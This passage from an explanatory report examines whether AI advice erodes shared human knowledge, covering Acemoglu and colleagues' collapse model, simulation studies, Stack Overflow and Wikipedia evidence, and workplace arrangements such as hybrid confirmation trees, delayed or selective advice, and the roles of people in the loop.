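In the model, better pooling of human discoveries always helps. If the community in the illustration doubled *K*, for example by connecting two groups that had never shared their findings, it would be right about the general part 76% of the time with an AI of precision 3, instead of never. But the added benefit shrinks quickly, and for very large communities the precision at which knowledge collapses grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool what they learn.

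Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an AI that improves pooling as well as advice. General knowledge still disappears as the AI's precision rises without limit, unless pooling improves fast enough. To prevent this with the illustration's elasticity of 5, pooling would have to increase by a factor of more than about 12 for each extra unit of precision, compared with about 1.6 for an elasticity of 1.

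In another extension, the AI makes its own discoveries, which the researchers call synthetic data. This extension is meant for fields where a machine can check its own answers, such as games and formal mathematical proofs. The discoveries add to the stock of shared knowledge at a fixed rate without human effort, so the stock can no longer reach zero. More precise advice still lowers it, as long as the AI's discoveries can't fully replace human ones.

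Even a few machine discoveries can matter a great deal. In the illustration, discoveries worth less than 1% of what people used to contribute would keep the community right about the general part 82% of the time, even with the AI that would otherwise cause a total collapse. So little is enough because people were producing far more general knowledge before the AI than they needed to get most of the benefit. A community with less to spare would need more machine discoveries.

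The researchers describe a third extension as letting people choose what to learn, but its equations still let them choose only how hard to work. The extension instead loosens the link between that effort and general knowledge. If people's contribution to general knowledge falls proportionally less than their effort, collapse requires a higher elasticity. For example, if halving their effort reduced the contribution by only about 30%, the critical elasticity would be 8 instead of 4. If the contribution didn't depend on effort at all, AI advice could not reduce it.

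### Should someone limit the accuracy of advice?

The welfare peak leads to a proposal that a regulator have random noise added to an AI's advice, to keep its precision at the level that maximises long-run welfare. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, presents this two-phase policy as generally necessary. In the paper itself, however, a community with enough general knowledge can skip the suspension.

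In the illustration, a regulator would limit the AI with a precision of 3 to a precision of about 2. The first generation's payoff would be 87 instead of 91, but the second's would be 86 instead of 82, and later generations would avoid the collapse. Some people alive now would receive worse advice so that others could know more later. In medicine, that could mean withholding a correct diagnosis from a patient.

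A suspension would do more harm. The researchers judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so the harm from any finite suspension, whether it lasts one generation or fifty, does not count against a policy. A regulator who cared about the people living through the suspension might choose a looser cap or a gradual one.

The best cap on the AI's precision also depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured. In the community with an elasticity of 1, where no collapse would happen even without a cap, limiting the AI's precision to 2 instead of 5 would lower the long-run payoff from 94 to 91.

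Kallel and El Louadi think an international limit would be politically infeasible. No company wants to make its product worse, accuracy has too many dimensions to specify easily, and governments would struggle to verify compliance abroad. They see more scope for rules in particular professions, many of which already regulate advice, and for better pooling of human knowledge, which does no harm in the model even when overdone.

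### Two other routes to the same worry

Shared knowledge could also narrow because of what the AI's answers contain, even if people keep searching. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) starts from the premise that language models tend to give typical answers and omit unusual ones. For instance, a model asked what causes inflation might answer "monetary policy", which isn't false but leaves out other schools of economic thought.

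Peterson simulates knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People can draw a sample from the whole distribution or a cheaper one from the AI, which covers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. They choose according to how much each source has recently improved public knowledge. The simulation estimates public knowledge from the last 100 samples and measures its distance from the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

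After nine generations, public knowledge is at a distance of 0.09 if the AI's samples cost as much as the others, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they are 50% cheaper. People who quickly learn that rare ideas have become valuable can offset much of the discount's effect, because they go back to sampling from the full distribution.

These results depend on two strong assumptions. The first is a cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations, which removes more than 40% of everything there is to know. When Peterson moved it to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The second is that each new generation takes the public knowledge it inherits for the full range of what exists. Without that assumption, the tails thin out once and then stay as they are. Knowledge would keep narrowing less easily in a field where old books and data remain in use than in one where everyone starts from the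 latest summary.

A third model is based on a puzzle that Alan Rogers described in 1988. Suppose people can investigate a changing world themselves, which takes effort, or copy someone else, which takes none. Copying helps only while enough others are investigating. As more people copy, the information they copy becomes older and less reliable, until copying is no better than investigating. At that point, the average person does only as well as if copying had never been possible.

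*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI to a simulation of this puzzle. The simulation had 1,000 people, and the best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing in each time step. Investigating succeeded about 63% of the time after penalties. Consulting the AI carried no penalty, and the AI was as well adapted as the average person in the previous step. In the long run, about 58% of people were well adapted, with or without the AI.

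AI that is easy to consult therefore gives no lasting benefit in this simulation. It also does no lasting harm, because people can always go back to investigating, which works as well as it ever did. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people don't have that fallback, because one person's effort is worth less once others have stopped contributing general knowledge.

Collins and colleagues also tested ways to improve the result. Blocking access to the AI whenever people would do better by investigating made them rely on it much less, but did not raise the average. The average did rise when people could investigate after the AI gave them a wrong answer, though this requires them to recognise that the answer is wrong. It fell again when each use of the AI made a person 10% less likely to succeed at investigating, as might happen if individual skills faded. When people could also learn from each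 other, which took more resources but did not reduce their skill, they came to prefer that, and the average stayed high.

### What happened on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The most widely cited evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell about 25% relative to comparable platforms. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), posts about the most widely used languages fell the most, and other research found that the decline was concentrated among newer users.

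The questions people still post are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, posted between 2020 and 2025. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% before ChatGPT's release to about 6.7% three years after it. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% over the 2020 to 2025 period.

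Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. But the larger share of advanced questions isn't enough to show this, because the total number of questions also changed. If people were asking over 72% fewer questions by the end, they were asking fewer advanced ones too.

The kind of question that disappeared matters more than the number. Easy questions declined mainly on subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered thoroughly, where a new post would usually have added little. One tag for questions about OpenAI's programming interface, a subject with few earlier posts, grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total. Programmers seem to keep asking in public about subjects where an AI has had little to learn from, which are also where people are most likely to know something it doesn't.

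Not every community declined. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined forums whose questions a language model could answer directly. Monthly posts rose by 5.1% relative to comparison forums. The rise could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Larger changes came later, outside the study's main period. The paper also cites a study that found an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities, so the evidence is mixed even within Reddit.

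On Wikipedia, reading seems to have changed more than writing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles. It calls the evidence of a fall in edits to those articles "suggestive, though inconclusive". Acemoglu and colleagues more confidently describe a decline in both reading and writing. An earlier comparison of twelve language editions, *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), found no evidence that ChatGPT had affected the number of edits or editors.

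A drop in readership doesn't directly reduce the stock of knowledge. It could eventually, since some readers become editors, but the studies above don't show that this has happened.

#### Less posting or less knowledge?

A missing Stack Overflow post can mean several things. A programmer may have asked a chatbot a question that the site had already answered, in which case the public loses almost nothing. She may have solved a new problem with the chatbot's help and told nobody, so the knowledge exists but doesn't spread. Or she may have accepted a fix without finding out why it worked, so nobody learns the general lesson.

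Only the last of these is the withdrawal of effort that Acemoglu and colleagues model. The second would be a fall in *K* in their equations, because people would learn as much as before but pool less of it. Better pooling would address that directly, whereas making the advice less accurate would address it only indirectly. Kallel and El Louadi call the general problem erosion versus relocation, and note that reasoning may have moved to private chats, company wikis and the data that AI developers use for training. Researchers can't distinguish erosion from relocation by counting posts on one website.

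If a developer trains its next model on private chats, some of that knowledge may reach the public again through the model's answers. But outsiders couldn't inspect or correct it as they can a post on Stack Overflow, and they would depend on the developer for access. Only the AI companies and employers hold the data needed to measure how much knowledge has moved in this way.

### Can the model absorb the main objections?

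Some of the model's assumptions overstate how readily people stop learning. Everyone in the model lives for a single period, so nothing a person learns helps her later. A real junior doctor may study a case even when she has excellent advice, because she expects to treat similar patients for another thirty years. The model could include overlapping generations, as Ide's model of novices and experts does, and longer careers would probably slow the decline in shared knowledge. They wouldn't remove the underlying problem, because the doctor would still ignore how her learning benefits strangers, and she might expect equally good advice about every future patient.

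Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. In the model, each generation inherits all the shared knowledge without having to study it, and nobody gets worse at learning through lack of practice. If general knowledge had to pass from person to person, a generation that made little effort could lose some of it even in an unchanging world.

People also learn for reasons that the payoff leaves out. Kallel and El Louadi mention curiosity, professional standards, legal liability and reputation, and argue that the response to AI will differ greatly between occupations. Including such motives in the model changes the result. Suppose 1% of the people in the illustration kept learning as hard as before, whatever the AI offered. With an AI precision of 3, the community would then settle at being right about the general part 85% of the time. A total collapse requires almost everyone to stop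 learning, so an average elasticity is a poor guide to what happens in a community that contains a few enthusiasts and makes good use of what they find.

Total collapse also depends on context-specific knowledge being worthless without general knowledge. If a patient can benefit from a correct prescription without anyone nearby understanding the disease, people still have some reason to learn about their own case when general knowledge is gone. They would produce a little general knowledge as a by-product, so the stock of it would not stay at zero, though it could still be very low.

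AI that makes its own discoveries is harder to account for. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere, and propose adding a term for such discoveries to the law of motion. Acemoglu and colleagues' extension already has such a term, but it is fixed, so better advice always lowers the stock of shared knowledge. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, the AI's contribution depends on its accuracy. If advances that improve its advice also improve its research, shared knowledge could grow even as people put in less effort. Whether the AI's contribution outweighs the loss of human effort may vary by field, depending on whether the AI can check its own discoveries or still needs people to check them.

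## Which working arrangements keep human knowledge in use?

An organisation can decide who sees an AI's advice, when they see it, and how much work they do without it, though it has little influence over what a whole society knows. Earlier sections covered personalising advice, displaying the AI's certainty, dividing cases by difficulty and limiting the precision of advice. Other arrangements let people form a judgement before they see the AI's advice, or reserve some work for people alone.

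### A second person who hasn't seen the advice

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, the organisation accepts their answer. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's advice, and that person's answer is final. Every final decision therefore matches at least one person's judgment.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of these decisions. Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all three make errors independently. Then

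tree accuracy = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term counts the cases that the first person and the AI both get right, which is 56 of the 100 in the example. The second counts those where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her (9.8). The third counts those where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it (16.8). The total is 82.6, compared with 80.2 for the advised person and 80 for the AI alone.

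The tree and the advised person each keep 9.8 of the 14 correct answers that only the person had. The tree does better overall only because it keeps 16.8 of the 24 correct answers that only the AI had, compared with 14.4 for the advised person. The tree also requires a second person in 38 cases.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten datasets from published experiments, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, endoscopists diagnosed bowel growths, and lay people looked for deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, among other tasks. In each dataset, people had judged cases both with and without AI advice. The researchers simulated the tree by combining the AI's answer with those of each pair of people who had judged the same case without advice.

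The simulated trees were more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). In four datasets the interval includes zero, so the consistent direction across all ten is more convincing than some of the individual results. The trees needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, with an average of about 34%, or nearly eight extra human judgements for each additional correct decision.

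### More accurate, with fewer AI errors caught

The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In these disagreements, people who received the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The unadvised second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The table applies these rates to 100 typical cases.

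| Disagreement | Cases | Right with advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Only the first person is right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

The tree's advantage here is 3.5 cases rather than 4.45 because the rates are averages that were estimated separately. The rates are also approximate, because Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds in four of the datasets, where different people worked with and without advice.

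The tree is worse than AI advice at preserving unique human knowledge. In the 13 cases where only the first person was right, the tree discarded her answer more than half the time, while showing her the AI's advice would have lost only a fifth of those answers. The second person was little help because the cases an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. The tree still does better overall because the AIs were right 77% of the time on average, and an AI that accurate offers more good corrections than bad ones.

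An organisation that cares most about catching the AI's errors might therefore prefer to give advice. In the table, the tree gains 7.8 cases and loses 4.3, so advice is the better choice if letting an AI error through does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. The direction of the errors also matters, because the tree correctly identified more of the true positives, such as actual cancers, in every dataset but was better at clearing the negatives in only half of them.

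The tree may do more to keep human knowledge in use over the long run. The people in it judge every case they see without advice, so they keep practising, and the organisation can learn what they think independently. To do so, it has to store their individual judgements as well as the tree's final decisions. In the example, the final decisions correct no more of the AI's mistakes than an advised person's answers do, so they would be no better for training a new AI to avoid those mistakes.

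Berger and colleagues also asked whether advised people fall short because they can't tell right advice from wrong or because they reject too much of both. They used signal detection theory, a standard way to separate the two. With *u* and *w* again standing for uptake of right and wrong advice, and *z* converting a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve,

discrimination = *z*(*u*) − *z*(*w*)

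reluctance = −½ × [*z*(*u*) + *z*(*w*)]

Uptake rates of 34% and 20% give a discrimination score of about 0.4, where zero means accepting right and wrong advice equally often. They also give a reluctance score of about 0.6, where zero means no general leaning toward accepting or rejecting advice. The advised people therefore had trouble telling right advice from wrong and were reluctant to accept advice in general. The researchers' model correctly predicted which method would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

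The tree's gain over advice is smaller when people accept advice more readily. These data include the 21 endoscopists from earlier sections, who accepted 77% of correct advice by Campagner and colleagues' count. The tree's gain over advice was only 2.2 points for the experienced endoscopists and 1.1 for the rest.

### When the tree fails

The formula implies that the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of one person's odds. In the example, the person's odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.33, which squared is 5.44. The AI alone would therefore be more accurate than the tree if it were right more than about 84.5% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the tree would be right about 89% of the time.

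People who are barely better than chance have odds of being right close to 1, so squaring those odds hardly helps. Unaided participants spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy and the AI reached 87%, so the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%. In the reanalysis, the tree still beat plain advice on this task because people rejected so much of the AI's correct advice. But it did six points worse than advice when the experimenters also told people how accurate the AI was.

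Explanations did not generally remove the tree's advantage. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 versions of advice that included explanations or information about the AI's accuracy, and the tree was clearly more accurate than 11 of them. Three of those 11 comparisons are poor evidence because participants saw only highlighted words or example reviews, not the AI's prediction. The tree was less accurate than three other versions, all on the hotel reviews.

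The tree's accuracy depends heavily on the second person's ability. When that person came from the weakest third of participants, the tree was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate than giving the first person advice. When the second person came from the strongest third, it was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate, and the gain was largest when the first person was weak. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge first and reserve senior doctors for disagreements.

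A confirmation tree can save labour where organisations already consult several people. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the same team compared it with a three-person majority vote on six datasets. The tree was up to 10 points more accurate, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements because the AI replaces one voter. The advantage depends on the AI making different errors from people.

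All of this evidence comes from recombining old answers. In live use, the first person in the tree might take less care because someone else will settle disputes, and the second might behave differently if she knows that every case she sees is disputed. A large live trial is feasible, as *MASAI* showed by comparing AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading by two radiologists in a trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. But MASAI tested a different arrangement, and nobody seems to have run a similar trial of the tree.

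### Answering before seeing the advice

An organisation can obtain an independent judgement without a second person by asking the decision-maker for an answer before showing her the AI's. This takes her a little more time. A panel can also vote on its members' first answers, which keeps the variety that shared AI advice would remove.

People who have committed to an answer tend to stick to it whether or not it is right. In *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, regardless of whether it was accurate, and there was no sign that judging first made them better at telling when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

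Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*. People judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one of their experiments, 86 participants judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's answer beside the photographs, and 40 where they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table compares the two kinds of advice as percentages of all cases.

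| Outcome | Advice beside the photographs (%) | Advice only after a disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3 | 93.2 |
| Wrong, though the AI was right | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Wrong, as the AI was | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, because participants who answered first gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in only 0.9% of cases. That figure excludes another 1.9% of cases, in which the first answer already matched the AI's mistake and so no advice appeared. The 2.1% figure for immediate advice includes such shared mistakes. When they are counted for both groups, participants who answered first ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8% of cases, more often than those who received immediate advice.

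The AI was wrong only three times per participant in each condition, so there are few errors to compare. Seeing an implausible label beside two faces may lead a participant to look at them again, but a participant who makes the same mistake as the AI gets no prompt to do so. Showing the AI's answer after every first judgement wouldn't help in these cases either, because it would only confirm the mistake.

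Participants who answered first adopted 59% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. Their discrimination, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, far better than the average of 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' data. People are probably good at telling when an AI is wrong about faces, so this task would favour any kind of advice.

Redesigning the AI's advice doesn't reliably help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared an AI's overall recommendation with versions that added explanations, separate advice for each type of input, or both. The share of trials in which people rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI rose from 61.8% with the recommendation alone to 66.9% with both additions. But people had mainly become more willing to follow the AI, not better at judging when it was right. They could have reached 75% by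 always following it.

Delayed advice may also be unwelcome. *The Devil's Advocate*, from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that advice given after a diagnosis makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten the identity of senior experts. If so, the people with the most unique knowledge may dislike this arrangement the most.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

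People who answer before seeing an algorithm's estimate can still abandon a better answer afterwards. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) re-examined an experiment in which people estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In 36% of the predictions, the person's first estimate was closer to the outcome than the algorithm's. After seeing the algorithm's estimate, people made 32% of those better estimates worse.

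Noti and Chen therefore built a system that shows the algorithm's estimate only when it predicts that this estimate is more accurate than the person's. They trained it on 6,250 predictions that people had made without advice in an earlier experiment, about defendants whose later behavior the researchers knew. The system bases its prediction on the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate. If it predicts that the person's estimate is more accurate, it shows nothing and that estimate stands.

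They tested it with 1,096 online workers, who each judged 50 defendants. One group worked without advice, and another always saw the algorithm's estimate after giving their own. A third saw it only when the trained system displayed it, and a fourth saw it at random times. A fifth had a perfect adviser, which used the actual outcomes to show the estimate exactly when it was better than the person's. No real system could do this, but the group's results show how much there is to gain. In the table, a lower squared error is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.20.

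| Advice | People | Average squared error | How often people adopted advice exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 258 | 0.281 | – |
| Random times | 200 | 0.245 | 68 |
| Always | 220 | 0.230 | 31 |
| Chosen by the trained system | 218 | 0.219 | 74 |
| Perfectly chosen | 200 | 0.175 | 72 |

The trained system showed advice for 37% of the predictions and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. People who received its advice made better predictions than people who always saw the algorithm's estimate, but slightly worse predictions than the algorithm alone. With the perfect adviser, people beat the algorithm by a wide margin, so they had a good deal of knowledge that the algorithm lacked.

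People who received advice at random times also followed it more closely when it appeared less often (correlation −0.29). Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect" and suspect that people get used to constant advice and start to ignore it.

Constant advice also changed people's initial estimates, which they made before seeing the algorithm's. The algorithm never predicted zero risk for a defendant. People without advice did so in 10.5% of their predictions, and those predictions were more accurate than their predictions on average. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped predicting zero, even in their initial estimates, while those who had the selective system still did so 11% of the time.

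Noti and Chen treat this as evidence that selective advice preserves a human strength. The results do show that people pick up an algorithm's tendencies within 50 cases, and that seeing less advice prevents this. But defendants who look harmless are also the easiest to predict, so people's estimates of zero could be more accurate than their estimates on average without being better than the algorithm's estimates for the same defendants.

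Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people with the selective system wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%, so a court might not consider selective advice an improvement.

The main obstacle for an organisation is data. It would need records of judgements that people made without advice, and the true outcome of each case. Once everyone always works with advice, nobody produces new judgements of this kind, so the organisation has to collect them early or keep having people do some work without advice.

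#### Letting people ask

An organisation without such data can let people decide when to see the AI's advice. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's answer. They did so for 27% of the face pairs and judged the rest alone, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from when they saw every answer. They did slightly worse on the pairs the AI got right, because they sometimes failed to ask when they needed help.

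People may also judge ideas better when the AI waits to be asked. Przegalińska's *When working closely with AI backfires* describes an experiment in which 221 employees in Germany and the Netherlands developed a business idea with an AI built on GPT-4o. The AI took the initiative and contributed as an equal partner with some participants, but responded only when asked with others. Participants then chose the idea they thought was best from the session. Independent raters gave the chosen ideas an average of 2.76 out of 5 when the AI had been an equal partner and 3.24 when it had waited.

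In the second half of that experiment, however, participants wrote a plan for carrying out their idea, and those who drew heavily on the AI's suggestions wrote better plans. An AI that holds back while people choose an idea could therefore reasonably offer more help once they have chosen.

### Regular work without the AI

None of these arrangements guarantees that people keep skills they rarely use. An obvious remedy is to have them do some work without the AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, which gives guidelines for sonographers, cites a recommendation that training should preserve the ability to scan and interpret images unaided. The guidelines also state that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists across ten countries,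 respondents broadly supported measures against deskilling, but the survey did not test whether any of the measures work.

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned professionals to work regularly without AI and compared their skills with those of colleagues who always use it. The colonoscopy studies come closest, but they don't settle whether regular unaided work preserves skill. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though each still performed about 34 examinations without the software over three months. If the fall reflected lost skill or attention, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

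Working without the AI lowers accuracy when the AI is useful. If the person in the 100-case example judged one case in ten without advice, her average accuracy would fall from 80.2% to 79.2%. In a hospital, that one extra error in every 100 cases would affect a patient. Asking her to answer every case before she sees the advice would give her practice, if she takes the first answer seriously, and every case would still get the AI's help. This wouldn't suit a colonoscopy, where the software marks polyps while the doctor is looking for them.

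People could also practise on old cases with known answers. A hospital, for example, could select cases that its AI got wrong, which a doctor would otherwise see only occasionally, and mix them with ordinary ones so that she couldn't assume the AI was mistaken. This would exercise the part of her skill that the AI lacks, without risk to patients. Like the other proposals, it is untested.

Unaided cases can also serve as a test, but a useful test needs many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and as many afterwards. A department could manage that many, but a single doctor would struggle to.

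### Protecting novices

The evidence on learners is better, because experimenters can randomly assign people to learn something new with or without help. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in the Anthropic coding trial described earlier, which they report in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The engineers without an AI assistant learned more. This supports letting novices learn the basics before they get an AI, although the trial covered only one task.

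A longer experiment suggests that learners can use AI from the start if they don't control when it helps them. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by one of the researchers, describes a 12-week training programme for over 200 chess students. All received AI tips at moments the training platform chose. Half, selected at random, could also press a button for help whenever they wanted.

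The students without the button improved by 64% and those with it by only 30%. Students with the button played better during training but worse when the researchers tested them without the AI. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing the button made training feel less rewarding, so some of the gap came from less practice. Asking for help did harm mainly in positions that were difficult but within the student's ability, and made little difference in very easy or very hard ones.

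The students knew that they relied on the button too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Students who had spent more time on chess before the programme lost less, but stronger players were no better protected than beginners. All the students had some AI help, so the experiment can't show whether the automatic tips were better than no AI at all.

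Help on request thus held these learners back, although it did no clear harm in the face-matching experiment. The results probably differ because the experiments measured different things. Someone who asks for help with a hard case may make a better decision about that case but learn less from it. An employer could reasonably let experienced staff request advice freely while restricting it for trainees.

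An employer may have little reason to train people without an AI. Trainees who work without one are slower and make more mistakes, and they may take their skill to a competitor. As in Ide's model of novices and experts, those who pay for the training don't receive all of its benefits.

### The arrangements compared

The costs in the last column are those that the studies measured or that follow directly from the arrangement.

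| Arrangement | Kind of loss it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Fading skill and missing records of unadvised judgement; it overrules more correct human answers than advice does | Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of ten datasets: 4.45 points more accurate than advice; no live trial and no test of skills | A second person in 20% to 49% of cases |
| Answering before seeing advice | Giving way to wrong advice, fading skill and missing records | Less agreement with right and wrong advice in *Who Goes First?*; no clear gain in accuracy for Kokje and colleagues; no test of skills | Extra time on each case; people may reject more right advice |
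| Advice only when likely to help | Giving way to wrong advice and imitating the AI | Noti and Chen's experiment with 1,096 lay people: more accurate than constant advice | Past unadvised judgements with known outcomes; more missed high-risk cases |
| Advice on request | Giving way to wrong advice and fading skill | About the same accuracy as constant advice for Kokje and colleagues; less learning in the chess experiment | People don't always ask when they need help, and learners ask too often |
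| Regular work without AI | Fading skill and missing records | Recommended by professionals, but no randomised test | Lower accuracy on the unaided cases |
| Restricted AI for novices | Skill that never forms | Shen and Tamkin's coding trial; a 12-week chess experiment | Slower work during training, with benefits that may go to another employer |

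## When is the person in the loop a decision-maker, and when only an input?

In a hybrid confirmation tree, people supply answers and a fixed rule turns those answers into a decision. With ordinary AI advice, one person has the final say but may only repeat what the AI recommended. To find out who is really deciding, an organisation can ask four questions about each person in the loop:

- Influence: does the outcome change when her judgement changes?
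- Means: does she have the information and time to disagree?
- Control: can she set the question or stop the process?
- Responsibility: does she answer for errors?

A person in the loop is a decision-maker if they have influence, means and control, and a mere input if they have none of these. Most people fall in between. Holding someone responsible doesn't make them a decision-maker, but looking at who is held responsible shows whether an organisation blames people for decisions they could not have changed.

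Influence is the easiest to test. Employers can count how often staff override the AI, but a low count may only mean that the AI is usually right. Employers learn more by mixing in cases where they know the AI's recommendation is wrong. If a reviewer sees 20 such recommendations and approves them all, she probably catches fewer than 14% of errors like these.

If the cases in the 100-case example are yes-or-no questions, we can calculate the person's influence. When the AI is right, changing her first judgement changes the outcome 40% of the time, because the AI's advice would correct her in the other 60%. When the AI is wrong, the outcome changes 70% of the time. The AI is right in 80 of the 100 cases, so her influence averages 46%. Someone who approves everything the AI recommends has no influence, even if her contract lets her reject anything.

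Low influence alone doesn't make someone a mere input. A voter in a national election almost never changes the result, but voters together choose the government and can later replace it. An organisation should therefore consider the influence people have as a group as well as individually.

### Four roles

#### The adviser's client

Some American judges see a computer program's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider scores from one such program, COMPAS, but that the scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must explain which other factors support the sentence. The report that contains the score must also warn judges about the program's limitations, including that its developer keeps the method secret.

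A judge in this position has a lot of control. She can question the defendant, ask for more evidence and ignore the score, and a higher court can review her sentence. But she is less equipped to disagree with the score. She may have information about the defendant that the program lacks, but she can't see how the program weighs the facts. She therefore can't tell how much of the score repeats what she has already considered, and may count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with X-rays.

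A judge's written reasons don't show how much influence she had, because she can find good reasons for a sentence she would not have chosen without the score. A court could measure judges' influence by having them record a provisional sentence before they see the score.

#### The approver

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

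Survey respondents usually felt that AI saved them mental effort, though less often when they were evaluating something (55% of examples) than when they were trying to understand something (79%). Their descriptions suggest that their effort shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it. The survey doesn't show that they now mainly check AI output.

Many of these participants had more control than an approver would, because they wrote the requests and could rewrite or discard the results. One participant, who directs a concert, found the AI's suggestions "very American-centric" and used unique human knowledge of local circumstances to choose a suitable repertoire.

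Others lacked the means to disagree. Of the 319 participants, 58 described difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject, and 44 mentioned lack of time. A sales representative with a daily quota said there was little room to think about the results. These figures come from free-text responses, so other participants may have had the same problems without mentioning them.

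In Lee and colleagues' study, the odds that someone reported thinking critically about a task were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability. These are correlations between self-reports, and the researchers warn that some participants confused saving effort in general with putting less effort into critical thinking.

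Approvers who work through a queue of cases have less control. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor there, says human oversight of Gmail's spam protection doesn't always work because the overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Suppose a reviewer gets 200 cases in an eight-hour day and needs ten minutes to form her own opinion of each. She has time for only 48 of them, or 24%. Unless she can guess which ones need attention, about three quarters of the AI's mistakes will go unchecked, however skilled she is.

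#### The supplier of labels

People can shape an AI without deciding any of the cases it later handles. The personnel managers at JP Morgan Chase influenced the rule for assessing candidates, but they stopped judging individual candidates once the bank automated the assessment. Doctors can have even less control. At the healthcare company Sühr and colleagues describe, the company chose the standard for judging its AI, and each doctor's diagnosis contributes a little to that standard.

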